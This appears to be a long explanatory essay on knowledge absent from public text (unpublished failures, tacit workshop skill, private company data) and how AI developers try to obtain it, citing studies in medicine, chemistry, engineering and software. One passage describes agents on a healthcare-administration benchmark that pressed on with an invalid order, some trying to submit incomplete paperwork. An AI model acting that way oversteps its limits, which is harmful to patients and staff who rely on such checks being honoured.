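AUROC, like correlation, ignores scale, so a model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) describes models that learn from hospital records to simulate a patient's possible futures. If the patient returns to hospital in 60 of 100 simulations, the predicted risk is 60%. Before treating that figure as a real risk, a hospital needs to check that about 60% of such patients do return. Jiang, Chen and colleagues checked this for the fine-tuned versions of Lang1 and found them well calibrated.

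### Forms, faxes and insurers

American doctors spend about a quarter of their time with patients, and much of the rest goes on documentation, insurance and scheduling. Medical papers rarely explain how to do this work, and staff mostly learn it from each other. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes HealthAdminBench, a test for AI agents based on watching such staff at work. Experts designed 135 tasks for agents to carry out in imitations of a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system. An agent might have to find the right codes in a patient's chart, download the supporting documents, attach them to a request on the insurer's website and record the confirmation.

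The best agent completed 36.3% of the tasks. Another agent got 82.8% of the individual steps right, but tasks had about a dozen checks on average, and a single missed step made the whole task a failure. In one task, the agent had to process an order for a feeding pump. The required medical evaluation was more than six months old, which made the order invalid, so the agent should have stopped and recorded the reason. Many agents could read the date but carried on, and some tried to send the incomplete paperwork.

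Missing knowledge explains only some of these failures. Agents also lost track of information over long tasks and avoided downloading and uploading files. These are general weaknesses, and the results date from April 2026, so newer models may not share them. The test was also easier than the real job in some ways, since it left out logins and session timeouts.

The researchers trained an open model on just 100 of these tasks. Its success rate on tasks it had not seen rose by 23 percentage points, which put it ahead of the strongest commercial model in that comparison.

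## Engineering: unreported failures, workshop skill and private code

Much engineering work leaves no equivalent of a hospital's patient records, which exist even when nobody publishes the results. If a new alloy cracks or a reaction produces brown sludge, the only record may be a line in somebody's notebook, so the next team to have the same idea will find nothing in print. Skilled workers also know things about their machines that they have never written down, and companies keep most of their code, drawings and databases private.

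Chemistry provides the best measurements of missing failures, because a laboratory can go back and run the experiments that others left out.

### Failed and untried reactions

In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College trained a program partly on failures that their laboratory had never published. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* reports that they gathered data on nearly 4,000 reactions, run over a decade, for making crystals of vanadium selenites. They described each reaction by almost 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary between two classes, to separate the successes from the failures. The conditions it chose for new combinations of ingredients produced crystals in 89% of cases, compared with 78% for the conditions the chemists chose.

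A program trained only on published recipes would have struggled to find that boundary, since nearly all its examples would have been successes. The Haverford team make this point in *Rolling the dice again*, a later look back at their work. Their contest with the chemists does not show how much of the 11-point lead came from the failures and how much from the program's ability to handle hundreds of properties at once. But the notebooks clearly contained knowledge the chemists had not extracted. When the team converted the program into a flowchart, they learned that polarizability (how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's charge) mattered in a way their experience had not suggested.

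Even if researchers published every failure, the literature would still leave out the experiments that nobody tried. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,010 published crystal structures of metal oxides made with amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. Chemists had used 415 different amines, but the most popular 17% appeared in 79% of the structures.

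The team tested whether popular amines work better than others, using 55 that suppliers sell at similar prices. Of these, 27 were popular and 28 were rare or absent from the published structures. The team ran about ten reactions with each amine under partly random conditions, 548 in all. At least one reaction gave a crystal good enough to publish for 17 of the popular amines and 21 of the others. Popularity therefore did not predict success, and chemists most likely choose popular amines because they have seen them work before.

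The same habit narrowed the conditions they tried. Three years of the laboratory's notebooks record 557 vanadium borate reactions, almost all of which students ran at pH 8, following an earlier published report. Jia and colleagues trained simple programs on 467 of these reactions and others on 370 random ones, then tested both on 110 new reactions. The best program trained on the notebooks was right 69% of the time, little better than the 63% it would have scored by always predicting failure. The best program trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time.

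This gap arose because the students had rarely strayed from the usual recipe. Missing failures cannot explain it, because the notebooks included them. The notebook-trained program recognised only 46% of the reactions that worked, compared with 85% for the other program. In all 23 cases where the two disagreed, the notebook-trained program predicted failure, and it was wrong in 16. So a record shaped by habit can make a program predict failure too often for unusual choices, even while publication bias makes the usual ones look too good. This adds a first step to the selection model, because someone has to try something before anyone can write it up.

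### Learning what is popular

A larger literature does not necessarily help. Drug chemists constantly use the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that uses palladium to join two molecular fragments. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) collected more than 10,000 published examples of one common type of the reaction. They trained neural networks to predict the classes of base and solvent that chemists had used for a given pair of ingredients. They compared the networks with a rule that ignored the ingredients and always named the most popular choices. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the published choice was the first guess or among the first three.

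| | First guess | First three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Base (7 classes)** | | |
| Most popular choices | 76.8 | 93.8 |
| Best standard network | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| **Solvent (6 classes)** | | |
| Most popular choices | 29.8 | 75.5 |
| Best standard network | 51.7 | 81.2 |

For bases, the network had learned almost nothing beyond which ones were popular. Beker and colleagues conclude the same about solvents, where more advanced networks did no better. That seems too harsh, because a first guess that is right 52% of the time instead of 30% must reflect something about the ingredients.

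A more serious problem is that a network scores well by naming what the chemists used, whether or not something else would have worked better. The published record rarely shows whether it would have, since only 1,037 of the 16,748 reactions with a known catalyst, base and solvent had been run with the same ingredients under different conditions. A chemist may have picked a solvent because there was a bottle of it on the shelf, which a description of the molecules would not include.

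Private records can contain the same habits. In *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022) trained models on the electronic notebooks of the drug company AstraZeneca. About 90% of the time, the models' first three guesses for another common palladium reaction included the chemicals that the company's chemists had added. But the models needed regular retraining, because the chemists' choices kept changing. Some of that change was presumably progress and some fashion, and a list of past choices doesn't show which was which.

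### Language models and low yields

None of the programs described so far was a general language model. A language model is also trained on textbooks, reviews and explanations of why reactions work, so it might do better than a program trained only on a list of recipes.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* predicts that structured records of failure would correct models' optimism. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, using a narrower kind of language model that reads chemical reactions written as strings of text. They took a model trained on reactions from American patents and trained it further, either on successful reactions alone or with reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that resembled the successes and not the failures.

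With 220 successes and 748 failures, training on the successes alone gave 68% accuracy, against 63% for the method that also used failures. With only 22 successes and the same failures, training on the successes left accuracy unchanged at 55%, while the method that used failures reached 59%. That dataset was derived from another program's predictions. On results from real laboratory screening, using the failures raised accuracy by one to four points, whether successes were scarce or plentiful. Failures therefore help, but on this evidence a few hundred of them cannot replace a good supply of successes.

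General-purpose models markedly overestimate the yields of chemical reactions. A reaction's yield is the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the ingredients could give. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, with access to the software that chemists use. In 50 of these tasks, the model had to predict a measured yield to within 10 percentage points. The best model did so 26% of the time, no better than predicting the same number for every reaction. Where the true yield was below 20%, only one of 140 predictions fell within that margin.

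In one of the failures, for example, the reaction contained an additive that might poison the palladium catalyst. The reasoning of GLM-5.3, the model with the best overall score, included this possibility, but the model dismissed it as "speculative". It predicted a yield of 80%, while the measured yield was 0.5%.

As with forecasts for failed clinical trials, guesses that are too high for the worst reactions prove little by themselves. But every model's average prediction was also above the average measured yield, which is better evidence. A model that had learned from journals that publish the reactions that worked would overpredict in this way, though the *Crucible* team did not measure the yields in the models' training text and so could not calculate a pass-through.

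The models' choices of ligand are harder to explain by what gets published. A ligand is a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it behaves. In another set of *Crucible* tasks, agents searched for the best reaction conditions by choosing one experiment at a time and seeing the yield that chemists had measured for it. In most of the Suzuki tasks, an old and simple ligand called triphenylphosphine gave the highest average yield. Four models, including the three with the best overall scores, started with the more specialised ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine. On average, these four did worse on the Suzuki tasks than the weaker models.

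Yet triphenylphosphine is part of the catalyst in more than half of the published reactions that Beker and colleagues collected. The stronger models would have done better here by repeating the most common recipe. They may have learned the view, common in reviews and textbooks, that specialised ligands are superior. Nobody has tested that explanation, but a corpus does contain opinions about practice as well as examples of it, and the two can conflict.

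Published knowledge can still be a good place to start. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight and Regio, 2025) tested language models on six datasets in which chemists had measured every combination of conditions, with 768 to 5,684 combinations per dataset. The models found good conditions more efficiently than random search or Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. Their advantage was largest where few combinations worked. The paper recommends Bayesian optimisation for unfamiliar chemistry, continuous settings such as temperature, and balancing several goals at once.

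The *Crucible* results on this kind of search are less encouraging. The agents averaged between 0.20 and 0.46 on a scale where 0 is the expected result of random search and 1 is the best possible. Results worse than that expected result count as 0, so even an agent that picked at random would average above 0, and the lower scores may reflect little skill.

The published record has not improved much. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a review from June 2026, finds that reaction datasets still systematically exclude failed attempts. Adding those attempts would not supply the other details the datasets omit, such as how chemists purified and mixed the ingredients and how quickly they raised the temperature.

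### Building a laser from the literature

Physicists' success in building a laser once depended on details of this kind. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The following year Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. The laser was a good test of whether a laboratory had learned how to build one, because it either worked or it didn't.

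None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked at one. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but could not make it work and gave up.

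The missing knowledge was often mundane. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor in a laser. A circuit diagram shows that the capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how far away it should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the lead too long for the laser to work. A visit to another laboratory would have revealed the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

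Visitors could also learn which instructions to ignore. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, was led to believe that they had to be cut very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

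Only some of this was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Laboratories kept some of it secret because they competed with each other, and their staff often answered visitors' questions without volunteering more. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what journal articles contained was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other things went unsaid because nobody knew they mattered. The Canadians learned only from experience that another laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant.

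The study covered one device in a handful of laboratories, when the device was new and its inventors did not fully understand it. More detailed articles soon followed. One included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although an American laboratory following it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Knowledge that people first share through visits often gets into print later. The capacitor lead, for example, is now described in a magazine interview, where any model can learn about it.

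### Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

If much of this knowledge eventually gets written down, models should learn some of it, and recent tests suggest that they do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test about laboratory work in biology, which the company uses to judge whether its models could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them, so models cannot have memorised the answers.

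The test is meant to measure the kind of knowledge that Collins studied. To answer some of the questions, a person would need to know people in the field or track down a paper's authors. Others are about problems that only someone who had tried the work would recognise. All the models that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among scientists with PhDs. None scored above 80%, the score for the experts' consensus answers.

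Models are much further ahead of the experts in a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and what went wrong in experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all at least 17 points above the human expert reference score of 31%. As OpenAI's two baselines show, the gap between experts and models depends heavily on who the experts are and whether they may confer.

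These results are evidence that models know some of what practitioners leave out of papers. A model can piece such knowledge together from theses, manuals and forum posts, or work it out from how a process behaves. But the tests cover only part of a practitioner's skill. They leave out anything that nobody can put into words, because a question with a correct answer requires someone to state the knowledge. A written question also draws attention to the relevant facts, whereas the physicists who put their capacitors on the bench would not have thought to mention the length of the lead when asking for help.

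Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe the kind of skill that such tests miss. An experienced researcher can tell that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to fully explain why. They argue this but do not measure it, and a model trained on enough raw curves might learn to do the same. For now, an engineer who describes a fault well can expect useful suggestions from a model about its cause, but someone still has to look at the machine and notice what is odd.

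### Company data and popular code

Private systems pose a different problem, because the knowledge is written down but missing from the model's training data. Kayali and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Data Gap*, measured the effect on databases by asking language models to work out what each column of a table contained, a routine step in combining data from different sources. Models that did well on the usual public tables did much worse on tables from a real company, so the usual benchmarks overstated how well the models would work in a business.

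The team then changed the method, for example by arranging the possible labels in a hierarchy and letting the system learn new labels as it ran. These changes raised performance on the company's data to about the level reached on public data. The models could already do the work but had lacked the company's categories.

The slant of public text affects which tools a model chooses when it writes new code. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming problems that did not specify a language. The models used Python for 90 to 97% of the benchmark problems. Python is reasonable for short exercises, but the models also chose it most often, in 58% of cases, when starting projects it suited poorly. They similarly preferred well-established libraries (packages of ready-made code).

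A popular library is often the right choice because it has more documentation and more users to find its faults. But the models' preference was not a considered judgment. In 83% of the project tasks, they used a different language from the one they had recommended. Like PaLM with the colours of bananas, they had better information than their default behaviour showed. Someone starting a project can draw on that information by asking for a comparison of languages and libraries before asking for any code.

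### Experienced developers

The best-known evidence that unwritten knowledge matters in software comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

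The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%, so practitioners can think a model is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

METR considered many possible causes, including that the developers relied on knowledge of their projects that was not in the project files. Those files contain the code but may not record why someone wrote an odd-looking line, or which quick fix the maintainers have already rejected. Other plausible causes were the size of the projects, the developers' high standards and the unreliability of the tools. The trial could not show how much each cause contributed, so it does not measure the value of unwritten knowledge.

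Its main result is also out of date. METR's *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports on a later round of the experiment. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. If AI helps most with those tasks, the experiment missed the largest time savings. METR therefore considered the data only weak evidence of the size of the speed-up and began redesigning the study. The 2025 slowdown is no longer a good reason to expect AI to hinder experienced developers, although the repositories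 still do not contain everything their maintainers know.

### Why software is different

Models have improved faster at programming than one would expect if private knowledge were the main obstacle. This is partly because programmers publish an unusual amount of their working material. Public repositories contain finished code, earlier versions, bug reports and fixes. Programmers also post their error messages online and ask strangers for help, whereas chemists seldom do anything similar when a batch fails.

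The other reason is that a computer can run code. If a model writes a function, a program can test it within seconds and report which cases failed. Developers can repeat this millions of times in training, so a model can learn from what works as well as from what people wrote. Bisht and colleagues draw a similar contrast between mathematics and materials science. A proof checker responds within seconds, whereas a quantum-mechanical calculation on a new material takes hours and only approximates its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result.

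This advantage has limits even in software. A test can check only what someone thought to specify, so it won't show that a customer depends on a quirk the new code removed. Engineering calculations share some of software's advantages. A simulation can check a beam against a design load much as a test checks a function, so models could learn that part of the work in the same way. But the simulation won't account for the site flooding every March unless someone includes it.

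### Chips, factories and building sites

Chip engineers describe circuits in code that a computer can simulate, but companies guard their designs and the rules for making them. NVIDIA's *ChipNeMo* (2023) describes how the company continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on about 24 billion tokens, mostly from its own design files, documents and records of bugs. NVIDIA then tested the model on assisting engineers, writing scripts for chip-design tools and summarising bug reports.

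The largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 as an assistant and at writing scripts, and roughly matched it at summarising bugs. GPT-4 was a much stronger general model, so the internal documents must have supplied something it lacked. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because NVIDIA wrote the tests from private material. The models are also three years old, and the result doesn't show how a current general model would do if it could search the same documents.

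There is much less evidence from 2026 about manufacturing and construction. In the closest tasks in *Crucible*, agents turned written laboratory procedures into structured instructions, which they could test in a simulator of a liquid-handling robot. The models did better on these tasks than on any other subject, all earning between 63 and 72% of the credit. But the procedures were already written out, and a simulator doesn't have the worn seals or sticky valves that real equipment can have.

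Bisht and colleagues give examples, but no data, on making materials at scale. Their examples include solid battery electrolytes that tend to form impurities not noted in the published recipe, and families of compounds that several groups have tried and dropped without reporting the failure. A model that proposes one of these compounds may be repeating a failure that dozens of people know about, but nobody has counted how often that happens.

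Manufacturers keep records of scrap, and contractors keep records of final costs and delays, but published studies that compare models' estimates with these records are hard to find.

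## Giving models the knowledge that was never published

The simplest way to give a model unpublished knowledge is to include the relevant files with the question. A contractor who wants cost estimates based on the firm's own past jobs can do this without waiting for a developer to obtain the records. Other methods train the model further on a firm's records, examples that experts are paid to write, archives that companies sell, or the results of real decisions.

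### Showing the model private documents

In *retrieval*, a program splits a company's documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages that most resemble it and adds them to the prompt. The company can correct a document the same day, limit each employee's searches to files they may open, and check which passage an answer came from. All of this is much harder when a model has learned the knowledge through training.

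Retrieval suits knowledge that someone has written down clearly, such as a court's filing rules or a machine's service history. Publishers have begun to sell this kind of access. Lorica (2026) notes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that an academic publisher recently made selected books available for retrieval by AI research products. Lorica argues more broadly that information can exist without being usable by a system. A log entry that reads "same as last time, fixed as usual" may be true and helpful to the next technician, but a model can't do much with it.

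A search for similar passages also tends to miss connections that nobody wrote down. An engineer who describes a rattle may not get the note about a loose bracket if the note never mentions noise. This kind of search is also a poor way to find out how often something happens, because the five past jobs with the most written about them probably went wrong. To learn how often jobs overrun, the contractor should have the model write a database query that counts every job.

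### Fine-tuning on internal records

Fine-tuning on a company's records can teach a model the company's vocabulary and categories, and how its cases usually proceed. Training on internal text improved both NVIDIA's chip-design models and NYU Langone's Lang1, although labelled outcomes improved Lang1 far more than the hospital's notes did.

The model also learns the company's habits, good or bad. Models trained on AstraZeneca's notebooks learned which chemicals its chemists usually added, and a model trained on a builder's old quotes would learn what the builder charged, even if customers would have paid more. Confidentiality is also harder to protect. If a law firm fine-tunes one model on all its clients' files, the model might reveal one client's affairs in work for another. The firm must repeat the training whenever it moves to a new model, and a newer general model that can search the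 same files may do just as well as the fine-tuned one.

### Paying experts to write and grade

When a company won't share its records, a developer can hire people who have done the work. An expert typically writes a realistic task, a good answer and a *rubric*, which is a list of what an answer should get right. The model can train on the expert's answer. It can also attempt the task many times while another program scores each attempt against the rubric, so an hour of the expert's time can guide thousands of attempts.

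Lawyers, doctors and engineers now help train AI models for hourly pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes platforms such as Mercor that place them with AI laboratories. Experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. "Data annotator" ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in America.

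This work can supply much that practitioners know but have never had a reason to publish, though not what they are unable to put into words. Confidentiality agreements may also forbid them to share some of what they can explain. Rubrics can have the same weakness as practitioner surveys, since people tend to describe how a job should go rather than how it does.

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with an American university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, worried about putting their knowledge into training data, and struggled to design grading criteria because they knew little about how such models work. They took part because they trusted the institution and wanted to shape a tool for their own community.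 A laboratory that hires strangers can't count on those motives. When the team ran short of expert conversations, it turned to data augmentation, which creates more examples from existing ones and so adds variety of wording but little new experience.

### Tests that practitioners set

Practitioners also write and grade tests. The best known is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

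In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It has released several stronger models since, so 83% is unlikely to be the limit.

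These scores are strong evidence that models can produce professional work when given clear instructions and the right files. But writing those instructions can take much of a professional's skill, because someone has to work out what the client wants, which documents matter and what everyone in the office already knows. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers shortened the prompts and left out some of this context. The test also doesn't measure what happens after the graders read the document, such as whether a legal brief persuades a judge or a patient follows a care plan.

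In later tests, the model has to find more of the information itself. Mercor's APEX-Agents, from January 2026, puts agents in a simulated office full of files and gives them tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote. The best agent at launch completed about 24% of the tasks on its first attempt, and newer models have probably raised that figure. The tasks and grading differ from GDPval's, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much a clear brief helps.

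### Buying company archives

Company archives show the work that comes before the finished document. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trade in these archives, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, chat messages show engineers discussing possible causes, an email explains the solution, and the code repository contains the change. Of these, at most the changed code might appear in public text.

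Developers can train models on such records directly or use them to build reinforcement-learning gyms, which are simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks. Gizmodo reports that emails and messages from closed start-ups are commonly used for these gyms. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, gives no fixed market price. The value seems to depend on the conversations. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which builds gyms, said that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the discussions are varied and deep.

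The main brokers include companies that help start-ups shut down. One of them, SimpleClosure, offers to find buyers for a start-up's code and for "workspace data" that shows how its staff worked. It has handled more than 150 such deals and expects to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of 2026. The data company Protege had handled at least $100 million of data deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社.

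The table gives some recent prices for expert work and company records.

| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| An hour from a civil rights lawyer | up to $400 |
| An hour from a condensed matter physicist | $170 |
| An hour from a software engineer | up to $120 |
| A failed cryptocurrency start-up's code | about $25,000 |
| The same start-up's messages and documents | about $15,000 (payment pending) |
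| Internal records of Warmly, an AI start-up | up to $300,000 (offer refused) |
| Spirit Airlines' internal records | $10 million |

Spirit, an American budget airline that shut down in May 2026, had about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Google is paying $10 million for them, or less than two cents per message. The same amount would buy 25,000 hours of a lawyer's time at the top rate in the table, excluding platform fees. Shao (2026) reports in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* that a rival offered $12.5 million.

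These prices reflect what buyers hope to gain, but according to the Newsroom America summary, no company has released a test comparing training on real company records with the alternatives. Futurism's *Whale Fall* questions whether the records of a failed company are a good way to teach a model to succeed in business. They may still be useful for learning routine work, since employees of a failing company also fix logins and answer customers. They could also supply some of the failures that public text leaves out. But an archive doesn't come with labels separating the decisions that sank the company from the sound ones, and a model trained to imitate it would copy both.

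### Consent and confidentiality

Employees wrote these messages for their colleagues, and IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that companies often sell them without the employees' knowledge. No US federal law bans such sales, although law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that employers should first get express consent. The money usually goes to creditors and investors. Attorney Greg Ewing calls the data "legally radioactive". Europe is stricter, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that a defunct company there still can't sell customer records it had no right to sell while it was operating.

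The Spirit sale caused the largest dispute so far. The flight attendants' union objected soon after the announcement. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) complained that the agreement's privacy terms covered customers but never mentioned employees. Both are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the union in court. In October, 121 members of Congress wrote to the companies asking them to stop. They warned that removing names and email addresses may not be enough to make a set of records anonymous (Smalley, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*, 2026).

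Google then accepted tighter terms, and the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. The sale now excludes medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). An independent assessor must review the remaining data after identifying details are removed, and Google promised not to try to identify anyone. The judge approved the sale on 17 November. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy start-up, still expects someone to eventually connect the data to individuals if others copy, license or steal it.

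These protections are reasonable, but they also remove knowledge. An airline describes its mistakes in its safety and disciplinary records, so without them the archive has a gap much like the one in public text, though some mistakes will still come up in emails. New employees could also learn who knows what from a message that recommends asking a particular mechanic about a particular aircraft, but removing the mechanic's name removes most of that information.

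### Learning from experts' decisions

An expert who can't explain a skill can still demonstrate it. Cho and colleagues' study of arithmetic tutors tested whether a model could work out the rules behind such demonstrations. The study used 700 online conversations between novice tutors and pupils in the first five years of American schooling, each ending in a pupil's mistake. In one, a pupil gives 99 as the value of 6 times 9 plus 2. Expert teachers had later written what they would have said in place of the novice's reply.

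An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step method. The tutor identifies the error, then chooses one of ten strategies and one of ten intentions. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both the novices' and the experts' replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced a list of eight steps, one of which was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort.

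The team then recruited people with no experience tutoring mathematics and split them into groups that received different guidance. Each group had 85 to 99 people after exclusions. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

| Guidance for the novices | Gap to experts (points) |
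|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

The guidance in the last row was significantly better than all the others, and it brought the novices to about the experts' level on this scale. Similar tests in which models wrote the replies gave broadly the same result with two newer Claude models, but Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, could not extract useful guidance. With only one to three example conversations, the replies were erratic and scored no better than the experts' own.

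It is less clear that the model uncovered tacit knowledge. Its guidance led novices to write more caring replies than the experts' own explanation did, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60% of the replies by novices with the best guidance began with a phrase like "Good try". The model's list told people to start with encouragement, which the experts' method offered only as one option among many. When the model had to use three steps, as the experts' method did, its advantage disappeared, so some of the benefit may come from a concrete list that a beginner can follow.

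The team also had GPT-4o write replies using general advice from two university teaching websites instead of the extracted guidance. Overall scores did not differ significantly. Replies based on the public advice scored as well or better on caring, while those based on the extracted guidance scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness. Public text already contained much of what raised the scores, though the conversations added something specific to arithmetic.

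The scoring has limits too. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. Still, the method is cheap, and any firm that keeps records of its best people's decisions could try it. It would learn the most where it can check the extracted rules against results, such as whether the policies an underwriter accepted led to fewer claims.

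### Training on real outcomes

All of these methods start from what people did or wrote, so even a model that learns from them perfectly will share the practitioners' mistakes. Training on outcomes can avoid this. The model makes a prediction or takes an action, somebody measures what happens, and training rewards better results. This can teach a model things that no practitioner knows. For example, the Haverford chemists learned about polarizability from a program trained on their old notebooks.

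But most records show only the outcomes of what people chose to do. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Treatment can also hide a risk. In the 1990s, a program trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those who also had asthma were less likely to die. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

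Experiments solve this problem by trying options that people would normally reject. The Haverford programs, for example, learned more from randomly chosen reaction conditions than from the students' usual recipe. Experiments are cheap for code and some chemistry but expensive for bridges, and a hospital can't randomly send pneumonia patients home. Outcomes can also take years to appear, so developers may reward something quicker to measure, such as a customer's rating on the day of a repair instead of whether the boiler lasts the winter.

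### Whether the best knowledge is for sale

Some people argue that none of this will reach the most valuable knowledge, because it is valuable only while secret. Suppose a trading method earns one firm $5 million a year. If a laboratory put the method into a model with millions of users, competition might reduce the profit to $1 million a year for all the users combined. The laboratory could not charge them enough to cover the firm's loss, so it and the firm could not agree on a price.

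Other knowledge keeps its value when people share it. If a way to stop pump seals cracking saves one factory $50,000 a year, it would save a thousand other factories $50 million a year in total, so a laboratory could easily afford to pay the first factory for it. The factory might still refuse if the others were competitors, but a deal is possible. The argument about secrecy is therefore strong for knowledge that people use to beat each other, such as trading methods and bidding strategies, and much weaker for knowledge of how to make or mend things.

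Selling information also has a practical difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Company archives partly avoid this problem because they are sold in bulk, and the buyer guesses at the average quality. But a firm with one excellent method and a lot of ordinary email would be paid nothing extra for the method.

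Warmly's refusal fits the argument, though it is a single case. Mercor approached its founder eight days after Warmly announced that the software firm HubSpot would buy it, and he turned down all the offers that followed. A company that is still in business or has a buyer has customers and methods to protect.

Secrets still get out through hiring, however. The British laboratories that built a TEA laser often did so by hiring someone who had worked on one, and a developer that hires former bankers by the hour can learn some of what a bank would never sell. The law generally lets people take their skills to a new job but not their employer's trade secrets. That limit is hard to enforce when the knowledge becomes one item in a rubric that the old employer will never see.

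Bankruptcy removes a company's reason for secrecy, and its creditors want whatever money they can get. Bankruptcies should therefore regularly bring ordinary working knowledge onto the market, as Spirit's did. They are less likely to bring the best methods, because companies that had them are less likely to have failed.

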